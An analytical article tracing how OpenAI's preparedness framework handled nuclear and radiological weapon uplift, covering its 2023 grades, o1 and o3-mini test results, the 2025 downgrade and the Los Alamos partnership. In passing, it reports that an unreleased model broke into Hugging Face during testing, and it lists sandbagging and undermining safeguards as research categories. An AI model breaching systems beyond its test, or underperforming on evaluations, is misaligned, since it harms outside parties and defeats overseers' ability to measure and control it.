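# How OpenAI's stance on nuclear and radiological uplift from its models changed

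## What did OpenAI promise on nuclear and radiological risk in 2023, and how did it test for it?

In December 2023 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, released the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a policy for measuring dangerous capabilities in its AI models and deciding what safeguards those capabilities require. One of the dangers it covered was help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI moved the nuclear and radiological risks into a weaker class. Whether that was a retreat depends on what the company had promised before and how much its tests could detect.

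The policy centres on uplift, meaning the help a model gives someone towards a harmful goal beyond what they could get without it. A chatbot that recites a university textbook gives almost no uplift to a person who can borrow the textbook, even if the transcript looks alarming. Uplift also depends on who is asking, because an explanation that is useless to a nuclear engineer may give a first-year student knowledge they lack.

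Nuclear and radiological weapons are different, though official lists usually group them together. A nuclear weapon gets its energy from a chain reaction in fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium). A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material, or exposes people to it, without a nuclear explosion; the "dirty bomb" is the best-known kind. A nuclear weapon does far more harm and is much harder to make. States guard fissile material closely and few can produce it, so good advice is little help to a would-be bomb maker who has none. That reasoning applies much less to a radiological device, because hospitals and industry use radioactive sources every day.

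A preparedness framework is meant to fix a company's rules before the company has a finished model to sell. In it, the company lists the dangers, sets a limit for each, and commits to tests. Aleksander Madry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), "We really need to have science."

### The framework of December 2023

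OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, has four "Tracked Risk Categories": cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's capacity to act, copy itself or do AI research without human direction. The framework covers catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people. OpenAI planned to grade each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in every category, both before its safety training and other safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and after them ("post-mitigation"). For the pre-mitigation grade, it intended to test the most dangerous version of the model it knew how to make, including copies trained specially for the misuse in question.

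The four CBRN grades measured uplift and differed mainly in whom the model helped. A model rated Low was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A Medium model gave experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat, for instance by supplying tacit knowledge, the know-how that practitioners seldom write down. A High model could enable an expert to develop a novel threat, or enable someone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate course, to create any CBRN threat. A Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, enable anyone to create a known one, or run the whole engineering or synthesis cycle through connected equipment without human involvement.

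OpenAI would deploy only models with a post-mitigation grade of Medium or below, and would continue developing only those with a post-mitigation grade of High or below. If a model's pre-mitigation grade was High, the company also had to strengthen its security against theft of the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group would review the evidence and recommend what to do, the company's leadership would decide, and the board could reverse the decision.

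As written, the rule was strict for nuclear and radiological weapons too. If a model could have enabled someone with one undergraduate physics course to build a working radiological device, OpenAI could not have released it until safeguards lowered its grade to Medium.

The published grades could nonetheless miss a rise in nuclear risk, because OpenAI gave CBRN a single grade. It said it grouped risks for "operational efficiencies" and to keep the list compact. Read literally, the definitions gave the whole category the level of whichever of the four weapon types rated highest. Once biology had reached Medium, nuclear capability could rise from Low to Medium without changing the published grade.

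The text also emphasized biology. In its rationale for High, OpenAI called for drastic action "especially for biological and chemical risks", because their material requirements are "not as onerous". Its example for Critical is a novel pathogen comparable to a Class A agent, the most dangerous class under the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's system. Biological and chemical weapons plainly have less onerous material requirements than nuclear weapons, but it is much less clear that this is true compared with radiological weapons. OpenAI did not separate nuclear from radiological weapons when it made the comparison.

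The sample scorecard, where OpenAI sketched what its CBRN tests might look like, also focuses mostly on biology. In the first test, biologists with doctorates would write instructions for producing a biological agent, using either a search engine alone or a search engine and GPT. The second test would do the same with undergraduates. The model would be rated Low if GPT made no difference to accuracy, completeness or innovation. A sentence after each of these tests extends the finding to specialists or students in chemistry, nuclear and radiological fields. A third test, on finding DNA suppliers who do not screen their orders, has no nuclear counterpart. All the results are placeholders, and OpenAI labelled the page illustrative, so it did not commit to running any of these tests. The comparison with a search engine is still the right design, because it measures how much GPT adds, which is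 what uplift means.

OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and expected to refine them. An early outside review, *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document's existence but found it very vague in several places and its thresholds for Critical too high.

### Three nuclear tests on o1

A year later, OpenAI (2024) reported nuclear results in the system card for its model o1, published on 5 December 2024. A system card is OpenAI's report on a model's safety tests. The model was one of the company's first "reasoning" models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The card has a separate section on radiological and nuclear threats, with three tests.

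In one of them, nine specialists held free-form conversations with a pre-mitigation version of o1, which had not been trained to refuse. A senior member of OpenAI's national security team had recruited them, seeking varied experience in industry and government. They studied the framework's four grades, took a 20-question quiz on them, and then tried to find out whether the model could help someone create a radiological or nuclear weapon. They rated 32 of the 42 conversations Low and 10 Medium. Those totals include four conversations first rated High, which further reviewers lowered. The post-mitigation model refused every prompt that had led to a Medium or High rating, and it was rated "Low" for radiological and nuclear weapon creation.

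That "Low" is the closest the o1 card comes to giving nuclear risk a rating of its own. It appears in one sentence at the end of a test description, not among the card's official scores, because the framework had no separate nuclear category. The rating also depends on the model's refusals. A Medium rating meant meaningful help to someone already expert, and the specialists found that in about a quarter of their conversations with the unprotected model. For CBRN as a whole, the Safety Advisory Group did not let safeguards lower the grade, "to err on the side of caution". The same caution would probably have put nuclear and radiological risk at Medium.

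The other two tests were sets of multiple-choice questions. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer and a fellow at MIT's Laboratory for Nuclear Security and Policy, wrote both.

- The larger set has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, with an emphasis on subjects that matter for nonproliferation. Post-mitigation o1 beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, by 20%.
- The smaller set has 87 questions that call for expert and tacit knowledge, links between fields and some calculation. Most of its topics concern radioactive material or sabotage, and only two concern the making of a nuclear explosive. Post-mitigation o1 scored 70%. The large gain over GPT-4o had already come with o1-preview, the early version of the model that OpenAI released in September 2024, and scores had been stable since.

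From these results, OpenAI concluded that post-mitigation o1 "cannot meaningfully assist in the development of radiological or nuclear weapons". It cautioned that the testers had used no US classified information or restricted data (the legal category for American nuclear weapons secrets), so they could not assess certain steps in developing a weapon. OpenAI wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would need the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. In the web version of the card, OpenAI (2024) explains that it ran the preparedness tests on a near-final version of o1 and judged the results applicable to the released one.

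### What a multiple-choice score can show

o1's score of 70% shows that it knew a good deal about the subject, but the score is weak evidence for or against uplift.

Uplift is the difference between what a person achieves with the model and without it. Neither test had people attempt a task; the model only answered multiple-choice questions. Picking the right option is easier than producing the answer unprompted, and much easier than guiding a beginner who doesn't know what to ask through a long project. The score also doesn't separate knowledge that anyone could look up from knowledge that a person would have lacked without the model.

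OpenAI's account of the nuclear sets also mentions no human score to compare with the 70%. For a biological set that was also multiple-choice and on tacit knowledge, OpenAI reported that the median expert scored 57% and the experts' consensus scored 80%. A working nuclear engineer might get 50% or 90% on Hecla's 87 questions, so it is unclear whether o1 did better or worse than an expert would.

On those 87 questions, o1 scored about the same before and after safety training, presumably because the safety-trained model still answered them. The test therefore measured what o1 knew and could not show whether its safeguards would limit what it told a malicious user.

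A low score would not have been very reassuring either. OpenAI described all its preparedness results as a lower bound on what its models could do, because better prompting or further training might reveal more capability. Unclassified questions also probably can't cover the most dangerous steps in making a nuclear weapon.

The conversations with specialists come closer to measuring uplift, since people with relevant experience probed the model and judged its answers. But they judged transcripts against written definitions. Nobody compared a group that had o1 with a group that had only a search engine, the kind of comparison described in the 2023 sample scorecard. OpenAI came a little closer to that for biology: six experts worked on long-form questions with o1 for a week, and all six found it significantly useful beyond the internet. Their assessments were self-reported and there was no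 control group, but they were at least judging what o1 added to the internet.

### Biology produced the Medium grade

OpenAI rated o1 Medium for CBRN risk because the model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat. The nuclear tests did not affect the rating. The score appears at the top of the system card's chemical and biological section, which lists ten evaluations. The section on radiological and nuclear threats lists three and has no score at the top.

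CBRN had already been graded Medium before o1's full release, in OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024, which covers o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. The score appeared under the title "Biological Threat Creation", and OpenAI wrote that it focused its CBRN work on biology because biology had the lowest barriers to entry. The shared label could mislead even attentive readers. A critical post, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, noted that the grade had risen from Low for GPT-4o and summarised the finding as help for trained experts in planning "a CBRN attack", although the card's evidence concerned a biological attack.

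Sharing a category with biology did help nuclear safety in some ways. When biological risk raised the category's grade to Medium, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for all CBRN risks by filtering sensitive material out of the training data, writing new refusal policies and monitoring users more closely.

### The tests in early 2025

OpenAI (2025) ran all three nuclear tests again on o3-mini, a smaller and faster reasoning model, and reported the results on 31 January 2025. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February, includes only the two question sets for deep research, a system that searches the web over many steps and writes up what it finds.

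| Test | o1, December 2024 | o3-mini, January 2025 | Deep research, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with specialists (pre-mitigation model) | 9 experts, 42 conversations: 32 Low, 10 Medium | 10 experts, 123 conversations: 61 Low, 54 Medium, 8 first rated High and later downgraded | Not listed |
| 222 questions on nuclear engineering | 20% above GPT-4o | About level with o1 | 3% above o1 |
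| 87 questions on expert and tacit knowledge | 70% | About 10% worse than o1 | 74% |

The tests of o3-mini gave conflicting results. The model did worse than o1 on the expert questions, yet specialists rated at least 44% of its conversations Medium, against 24% for o1. This doesn't necessarily mean o3-mini was more dangerous. Scale, an outside contractor, had recruited a second group of specialists for o3-mini, and they may have asked harder questions or graded more severely. If so, the ratings depend a good deal on the panel. OpenAI did not discuss the gap. It reported that o3-mini's post-mitigation answers to the prompts first rated High were all Low, mostly refusals, and repeated its conclusion that the model could not meaningfully assist.

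The tests of deep research no longer included the specialists' conversations, which had been the only nuclear test in which a person tried to get help from the model. Biology kept an equivalent test, in which experts from Signature Science, a firm that works on national security and the life sciences, probed deep research for novel biological threats across 31 scenarios. Deep research scored 74% on the expert questions, the highest score yet but only four points above o1, which is a modest gain for a model with web access. Hecla's questions were not online, so the model could not have found the answers ready-made, but it could still look up other information.

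By this time biology was getting most of the attention. OpenAI wrote that several tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would be rated High. On nuclear risk, it argued, as it had not in the two earlier cards, that physical steps matter a great deal and that access to fissile material and the plants that produce it is tightly controlled, expensive and hard to conceal. This is a good reason to worry less about nuclear weapons, but OpenAI also applied it to radiological threats, which need no fissile material.

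OpenAI kept the caveat about classified information in both cards, along with the statement that a comprehensive evaluation "will require collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy". That statement was still there on 25 February, weeks after OpenAI had announced an agreement with the department's laboratories.

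## What changed in April 2025, and do OpenAI's reasons hold?

On 15 April 2025, seven weeks after the deep research card, OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has no CBRN category. OpenAI still measures biological and chemical capabilities at every major release, but it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities into a new class for further research.

### Tracked and Research Categories

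OpenAI's Tracked Categories, the capabilities it follows most closely, are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable). For each category, the company keeps a threat model, which describes how the capability could lead to severe harm, and two thresholds, High and Critical. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model needs adequate safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development too if it reaches Critical.

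A capability belongs in this class only if its risk meets five criteria, which OpenAI credited in part to Meta:

- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal path to severe harm that frontier AI (the most capable models) would enable.
- Measurable: OpenAI can construct or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model reaches the bar for severe harm.
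- Net new: without frontier AI, the tools of about 2021 would not allow the same outcome at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

Research Categories are capabilities that do not meet all five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. Four concern a model's own behavior: Long-range Autonomy, Sandbagging (underperforming on tests), Autonomous Replication and Adaptation, and Undermining Safeguards. The fifth, Nuclear and Radiological, is described by OpenAI as the ability to meaningfully enable the creation of a radiological threat, or to enable or significantly accelerate work towards a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". OpenAI attached no test or release rule to this description, although it is worded like a threshold.

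| | 2023 framework | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | A CBRN grade for each model, before and after safeguards | No promise to test at each release |
| Published results | In practice, nuclear results in the cards for o1, o3-mini and deep research | Test results promised for Tracked Categories only; research summaries "where feasible" |
| Threshold | Four grades, shared with biology and chemistry | None |
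| Bar on deployment | No release above Medium after safeguards | None specific to this capability |
| Stated response | Lower the grade with safeguards; tighten security if the unprotected model is High | Heighten safeguards and consider further action, in consultation with the US government |

The biggest loss was the restriction on deployment. OpenAI is still barred from releasing a model that can give a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon unless it has adequate safeguards. For a model that can give the same help with a radiological weapon, the only provision is the response in the last row of the table, which OpenAI labelled "potential".

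OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium grades for every category, because they had played no operational part in its work. But the specialists had used those grades to rate o1 and o3-mini for nuclear help. Without them, OpenAI had no published scale that would show a gradual rise in nuclear capability.

### What OpenAI still promised

OpenAI promised to develop threat models for every Research Category, work on better measurement alone or with partners, and share summaries of its findings publicly where feasible. It would periodically review the research and give the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which could recommend changes to the framework. On weapons, OpenAI wrote that it builds safeguards against high-risk queries and tests how well its models refuse them. It also planned to consult US national security officials on how to assess nuclear and radiological risks.

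The refusal tests have some value, but they measure how often a model declines a dangerous request, not how much it could help someone who got past the refusal. The other promises have no dates, and OpenAI decides what counts as feasible or periodic, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether the company had kept them.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, judged the whole document more harshly. They sorted its provisions by how strongly each one pushes OpenAI to act. For nuclear and radiological weapons, they found a request for research but not for systematic evaluation. They found no binding demand to evaluate any risk, since the chief executive can bypass the tests. By that standard the 2023 framework was not binding either, because leadership also had the final say, so the downgrade changed less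 than the table suggests. The downgrade still matters, because a company that breaks a stated release rule has to explain itself, while an undated research plan can lapse without anyone noticing.

OpenAI also promised to review the framework at least once a year. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the document, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The reasons were that OpenAI's Astra model might have reached Critical for cybersecurity and that an unreleased model had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. Neither reason concerned nuclear risk.

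### The argument for the move

OpenAI gave its reasons in one paragraph. It conceded that basic information on nuclear weapons design is public, but said that building a working weapon takes much more information and expertise, which is classified. It added that a builder faces physical barriers, such as getting access to fissile material and specialized equipment. OpenAI concluded that, because of the resources required and the legal controls on information and equipment, nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context".

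The premises are reasonable, but most of them support a different conclusion. Scarce uranium makes a bomb less likely, but an expert can still test whether a model explains a step correctly without owning the material. Secrecy is the only premise that limits testing, and it does so only partly. OpenAI had already acknowledged that limit when it tested o1, and it cited no new evidence in April.

OpenAI argued both that the risk is low and that it is hard to measure, but these claims call for different policies. A low risk would make it reasonable to test less, provided OpenAI says which facts keep the risk low and reassesses it when they change. If the risk is hard to measure, OpenAI can't be confident that it is low, and should either allow a margin for error or find someone who can measure it. A class with no threshold suits a low risk, but OpenAI's stated conclusion was about the difficulty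 of measuring the risk.

The low-risk argument is strong for a terrorist group without fissile material, but weaker for a state. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that language models could supply some of the tacit knowledge that a weapons programme lacks, and could also help produce fissile material. Inspectors have long watched that production because it is both a constraint and a warning sign. Turning the material into a weapon is harder to detect because it can be done in small laboratories.

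Allison and Herzog also give a reason to doubt that classification will prevent models from gaining competence relevant to weapons. Companies train models to be good at mathematics, coding and science because those skills sell, and this training also gives the models some of that competence. This is a plausible mechanism, not a measured effect. Allison and Herzog's simulations use index values chosen to illustrate the problem, and they think detection probably still has the advantage. They also acknowledge the more sceptical view that states may struggle to absorb new technology into their nuclear programmes.

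### Which criterion fails?

Nuclear and radiological capabilities probably fail OpenAI's "measurable" criterion. This is an inference from OpenAI's wording, because the company did not say which of its five criteria they fail and published no assessment against them. OpenAI wrote that capabilities are in the research class either because they need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously, or because they cause no direct harm but could weaken safeguards. Nuclear weapons do cause direct harm, which suggests that the first reason applies. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also describes Tracked Categories as areas where OpenAI has "mature evaluations".

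On such a reading, nuclear capability is clearly severe, and its harm is instantaneous. It is also plausible, since the criterion requires only an identifiable path and Allison and Herzog describe one. Whether it is net new depends on the outcome. Nine states already have nuclear weapons, so another state building one would not be new, but it would be new for a state to build one far more cheaply or for a small group to build one at all. OpenAI's wording on scale, actor and cost allows for both.

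The remaining criterion, measurement, allows OpenAI to adopt tests from others as well as write its own, so a test that the US Department of Energy designed and ran would qualify. Nuclear capability therefore fails the criterion only while OpenAI has no such partner.

OpenAI was also less strict about measurement in the categories it kept. A model reaches High for AI self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, which is hard to measure. Chemical risk kept its threshold even though OpenAI planned to prioritize biological tests and use them as indicators for the combined biological and chemical category.

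The result is nearly the opposite for radiological capability. A path to harm is easy to identify, and testing depends much less on weapons secrets. An attack's harm would probably also be immediate enough to qualify, even if crews could later clean up the contamination.

It is less certain that the harm would be severe. A dirty bomb would probably not kill thousands of people, although contamination of a city centre might cost enough to meet the economic threshold. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. It could have given the same reason for radiological capability, but it kept that among the areas that could pose a risk of severe harm.

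A radiological attack might also fail to be net new, because a determined group could perhaps have built a crude device with the tools available in 2021. But OpenAI still tracks chemical weapons, even though the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin in the 1990s. For chemical weapons, OpenAI set the High threshold at helping novices do what they could not have done alone, and it could have done the same for radiological devices.

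### Radiological devices

OpenAI devoted one sentence of its rationale to radiological weapons alone, writing that its nuclear work also informs its efforts on these "related but distinct" risks. It then said it would put nuclear research first because nuclear risks are probably much more severe.

Little of the argument about nuclear weapons applies to a dirty bomb, because building one requires neither fissile material nor much classified design knowledge. Some nuclear research would still be useful, such as work on how people obtain and handle radioactive material. But a state hiding an enrichment plant would want very different help from a model than an attacker with radioactive material stolen from a hospital. A test written for one could easily miss the help the other would want.

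Ranking nuclear and radiological attacks by severity also leaves out likelihood. A less damaging attack that many more people could attempt may deserve as much attention as a catastrophe that almost nobody could cause. OpenAI's best defence is that it has a limited number of specialists, that a nuclear explosion is the worst case, and that its models should refuse both kinds of request. This justifies putting nuclear research first, but does not explain why OpenAI gave up the radiological threshold when it could do much of the testing without access to secrets.

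### How people received the change

Outside reviewers mostly did not object to the nuclear change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, disliked much of the new document but wrote of this change, "I can live with that." He considers biology by far the biggest of the four CBRN threats and thought nuclear risk was still getting its proper share of attention. He was less satisfied with OpenAI's reasoning. He was surprised that nobody had yet solved the problem of classified information, and he would mostly have accepted a plain statement that nuclear and radiological risks were not the main issue.

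Mowshowitz objected more broadly to the Research Categories, arguing that a risk still exists even if quantifying it requires more research. He wanted OpenAI to keep tracking such risks using judgement, to treat a suspected High risk as High, and at least to define the thresholds. OpenAI could answer that a threshold nobody can test gives false comfort. That answer is not very convincing here, because OpenAI had already described the dangerous capability, and its description could have served as a threshold.

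In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman welcomed the Research Categories but had no opinion on the narrowing of CBRN to biology and chemistry. He noted that OpenAI had not made clear whether or when it would measure capabilities in those categories, and that it promised to publish results only for the Tracked Categories. Details of how a model was tested for nuclear capabilities could help an attacker, which is a good reason to withhold the questions and answers. But OpenAI could still disclose that a test took place and what it broadly found.

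The press concentrated on persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, lead with OpenAI's decision to stop testing for persuasion before release and quote several critics of that decision. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) also covers persuasion, along with the new categories on concealment and self-replication. Neither article mentions nuclear or radiological risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains the five criteria and gives examples of Research Categories, but nuclear is not one of the examples.

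OpenAI's announcement made the change easy to miss. The company gave persuasion its own entry, introduced the Research Categories as new, and put Nuclear and Radiological last in the list. It did not mention there that it had previously tracked nuclear and radiological risks, so readers had to open the framework itself to find that out.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology made a general criticism in the press that also applies to nuclear risk. She told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as AI systems were getting closer to them. The evidence that OpenAI's models were getting closer to nuclear risk is thin, because different panels of specialists rated o1 and o3-mini.

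Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that the framework exists to focus on catastrophic risks and is "not the be-all, end-all of safety at OpenAI". That is a fair answer on persuasion, which OpenAI handles through other policies, but a poor one on nuclear weapons, which are among the most catastrophic risks.

### Does secrecy rule out tracking?

Classification restricts what OpenAI can publish more than what it can find out. A government laboratory could question a model, keep the transcripts secret, and tell OpenAI only whether the model had crossed a threshold. Version 2 already allows outside testers and redacted results in the Tracked Categories. The arrangement would not be unusual, since OpenAI's rival Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons.

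OpenAI's strongest reply is that it could not commit a government agency to its release schedule, and a promise it was likely to break would have been of little use. It has to measure a Tracked Category at every covered release, and by 2025 it was releasing models more often and wanted automated tests that could keep up.

This is a good argument against promising a classified test for every model. OpenAI could still have promised one at longer intervals, or set a threshold and assumed that a model had reached it when no test was available. Its potential responses to sandbagging include a similar step, using a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. By April 2025 it also had an agreement with the Department of Energy's laboratories, which employ the people best placed to run such a test.

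## What does the agreement with the US national laboratories cover, and does it test OpenAI's models?

OpenAI announced the agreement on 30 January 2025, eleven weeks before version 2. It lets government scientists use OpenAI's models, including for work on nuclear security. Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos promised in its announcement to test whether those models would help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon.

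### What the two sides announced

The public terms come from OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) and a notice that Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) issued the same day. OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install o1, or another of its "o-series" reasoning models, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the country's other two main nuclear weapons laboratories, would share the machine. Only Los Alamos said that it would move Venado to a classified network.

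Some press reports made the agreement sound broader. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* puts the number of scientists getting access at about 15,000, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI partners with U.S. National Laboratories on scientific research, nuclear weapons security* puts it at "up to" 15,000. OpenAI had written only that the national laboratories host about 15,000 scientists, and gave no figure for users. Only three of the 17 laboratories share Venado.

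OpenAI listed six areas of work:

- basic science that supports American technological leadership
- new ways to treat and prevent disease
- cybersecurity and protection of the power grid
- energy and natural resources
- earlier detection of natural and man-made threats, "such as biology and cyber"
- fundamental mathematics and physics

Los Alamos gave much the same list, as examples of what the work could achieve. Neither list includes nuclear security, but OpenAI covered it in a separate paragraph, writing that the laboratories lead a programme to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials and weapons worldwide. OpenAI called this use "highly consequential" and believed that supporting it was critical as part of the company's commitment to national security.

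OpenAI promised to be "careful and selective" in reviewing how the laboratories use its models, and to have staff researchers who hold security clearances advise on AI safety. The wording leaves it unclear whether those researchers would also review the uses, though Engadget understood that they would. OpenAI did not explain what the reviewers would look for or whether they could reject a use.

### Using a model and testing it

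A Los Alamos physicist who asks a model how plutonium ages inside a stored warhead wants a good answer. Someone testing for uplift might ask a similar question while posing as a terrorist group or a state with a secret weapons programme, and would treat a good answer as a sign of danger. The tester would also have to measure the uplift and report it to someone able to hold back a release.

The January announcements promise the first activity. The review of use cases checks what the laboratories do with the model, and a consultation on AI safety could concern anything from wrong answers to leaked data. OpenAI came closest to promising the second when it wrote that it anticipated "broader safety collaborations" on CBRN risks, but it didn't specify a test, date or laboratory.

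The two activities can overlap a little. If weapons scientists find that a model helps them with a hard problem, that is some evidence that it could help another expert, which is roughly what a Medium rating meant in the 2023 framework. But these scientists have classified data, expert colleagues and a laboratory, so their experience would be little evidence of how much the model could help a novice, and it could overstate how much the public version would help an expert elsewhere. Their experience could also understate the model's abilities if the copy on Venado kept its ordinary refusals, because the scientists might never see what the model could do without them. OpenAI and Los Alamos did not explain in their announcements how that copy handles questions about weapons.

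Los Alamos had already agreed to test OpenAI's models for biological dangers rather than nuclear ones. In July 2024 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a joint study to evaluate the biological capabilities and risks of AI. OpenAI (2024) described the same project as a way to learn how scientists in a laboratory could safely use multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. OpenAI later wrote that it and Los Alamos had worked with wet labs, where people handle physical samples, to assess the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons. Los Alamos also assessed o1's reasoning, a general capability.

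The laboratory was capable of this kind of work, and both sides were willing to announce it. Their silence about a nuclear equivalent is therefore slightly stronger evidence that none took place, though not proof, since even the existence of such a test might be sensitive.

### What the models on Venado have done

The installation took several months. OpenAI staff arrived at Los Alamos in May 2025 with an armed escort, carrying o3's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, published in April 2026. Vox dates Venado's move to the classified network to August, but Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), first published on 8 May, describes the move as already under way, which suggests it began earlier.

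On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado for national security research. It named two uses: studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats". The second may well involve safety testing, but again the subject is biology. In a parallel notice, Teresa Robbins, acting head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2025), said the agency was using its computing power to support AI in analysing diagnostic data, designing experiments and running facilities. She did not mention testing the models themselves.

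The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, so its scientists study plutonium aging to help judge whether old American warheads still work. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* describes the deployment as research for the nuclear weapons stockpile. OpenAI's January paragraph emphasized preventing war and securing materials, which did not prepare readers for stockpile work, although Los Alamos's broader phrase "national security research" could cover it.

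Vox's reporter visited in January 2026 and found heavy demand. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, said he was surprised by how fast people had come to depend on the model. Mike Lang, who heads the laboratory's National Security AI Office, hoped to use AI to find less reactive explosives and weapon components that would be cheaper, easier and safer to make, but Vox gives no example of o3 having done so. Grider also said Venado can run simulated weapons through a thousand different explosions, though it is unclear how much of that involves o3. Officials did not let the reporter ask the model questions.

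None of these accounts from OpenAI, Los Alamos, the NNSA and Vox mentions anyone using the Venado deployment to test for nuclear or radiological uplift. Someone may have done so in secret, but the public record supports only the claim that weapons scientists use the model.

### Other dealings with the Department of Energy

On 28 February 2025, OpenAI and nine national laboratories held a one-day event for scientists to try OpenAI's models, including o3-mini. OpenAI's *1,000 Scientist AI Jam Session* (2025) lists the laboratories as Argonne, Berkeley, Brookhaven, Idaho, Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Princeton Plasma Physics. The scientists were to try problems from their own fields, judge the answers and give feedback that would make later models more useful to them.

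About 1,500 people attended the session and entered more than 20,000 prompts, according to OpenAI's *The First-Ever “Scientist AI Jam Session”*. The prompts covered subjects including nuclear energy and calculations for nuclear forensics, which traces where nuclear material came from. Participants, including nuclear specialists, were testing usefulness, and OpenAI could have learned something about what o3-mini knew. But OpenAI's summary contains no findings about misuse.

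OpenAI then signed a memorandum of understanding with the department on 18 December 2025. It supports the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that aims to use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes a framework for sharing information and leaves specific projects to later agreements. Testing the models for nuclear risk could be one of those projects, but the example OpenAI gave was fusion energy, and the only risk evaluation it mentioned was the bioscience work with Los Alamos. The arrangement was not unique to OpenAI, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) also lists Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories.

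*Advancing the next era of national science* (2026), which OpenAI published in July, offered about 2,000 researchers $4 million worth of access to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and committed $3 million to two research campaigns, one of them on superconductors. It also promised trusted laboratory leaders early access to selected models so that they could prepare "workflows, evaluations, and infrastructure". A laboratory would need early access to test a model for nuclear uplift before release, but the stated purpose was to help the laboratories use the models effectively. Bioscience was again the only field in which OpenAI described work on risk.

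### Does the agreement explain the April change?

OpenAI may have expected the laboratories to take over testing its models for nuclear risk in secret, though this is an inference. It had written in the o1 system card that full testing for this risk would need the Department of Energy. It then signed an agreement with the department's laboratories, and in April it cited classification when it stopped tracking nuclear risk.

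None of the announcements or press reports on the agreement supports that reading, and OpenAI did not cite the agreement when it explained the change. The timing also counts against it. In late February, after announcing the agreement, OpenAI still described the department's help with nuclear testing as yet to come. If Vox's date is right, o3's weights did not reach Los Alamos until May, so a test of that model on Venado could not have replaced OpenAI's own tests by 15 April. There is no public evidence that OpenAI was counting on future tests or on tests elsewhere, though either is possible.

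Biology was the one field in which OpenAI and Los Alamos had publicly agreed to evaluate dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI still kept it as a Tracked Category. Working with a national laboratory evidently didn't require OpenAI to give up its own tests or thresholds. OpenAI also dropped persuasion in the same revision, for reasons unrelated to the laboratories, which suggests that the changes came more from the new criteria than from any one partnership.

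A weaker inference is that OpenAI may have felt more comfortable giving up the public nuclear tests because it had a classified partner. That is a guess about motive, and even if it is right, it doesn't show whether the partner ever did the testing.

### The right experts, and a customer

OpenAI is the clearest advocate of the view that this relationship is good for safety. The laboratories employ people who know which steps in making a weapon are hard and who can legally discuss them with one another. OpenAI researchers with security clearances could, in principle, help them design a test. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who once worked at Lawrence Livermore, told Scientific American that the department already has the right infrastructure for the Genesis Mission, a large AI research project, partly because of its nuclear weapons work. The same computers and facilities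 would also be useful for testing.

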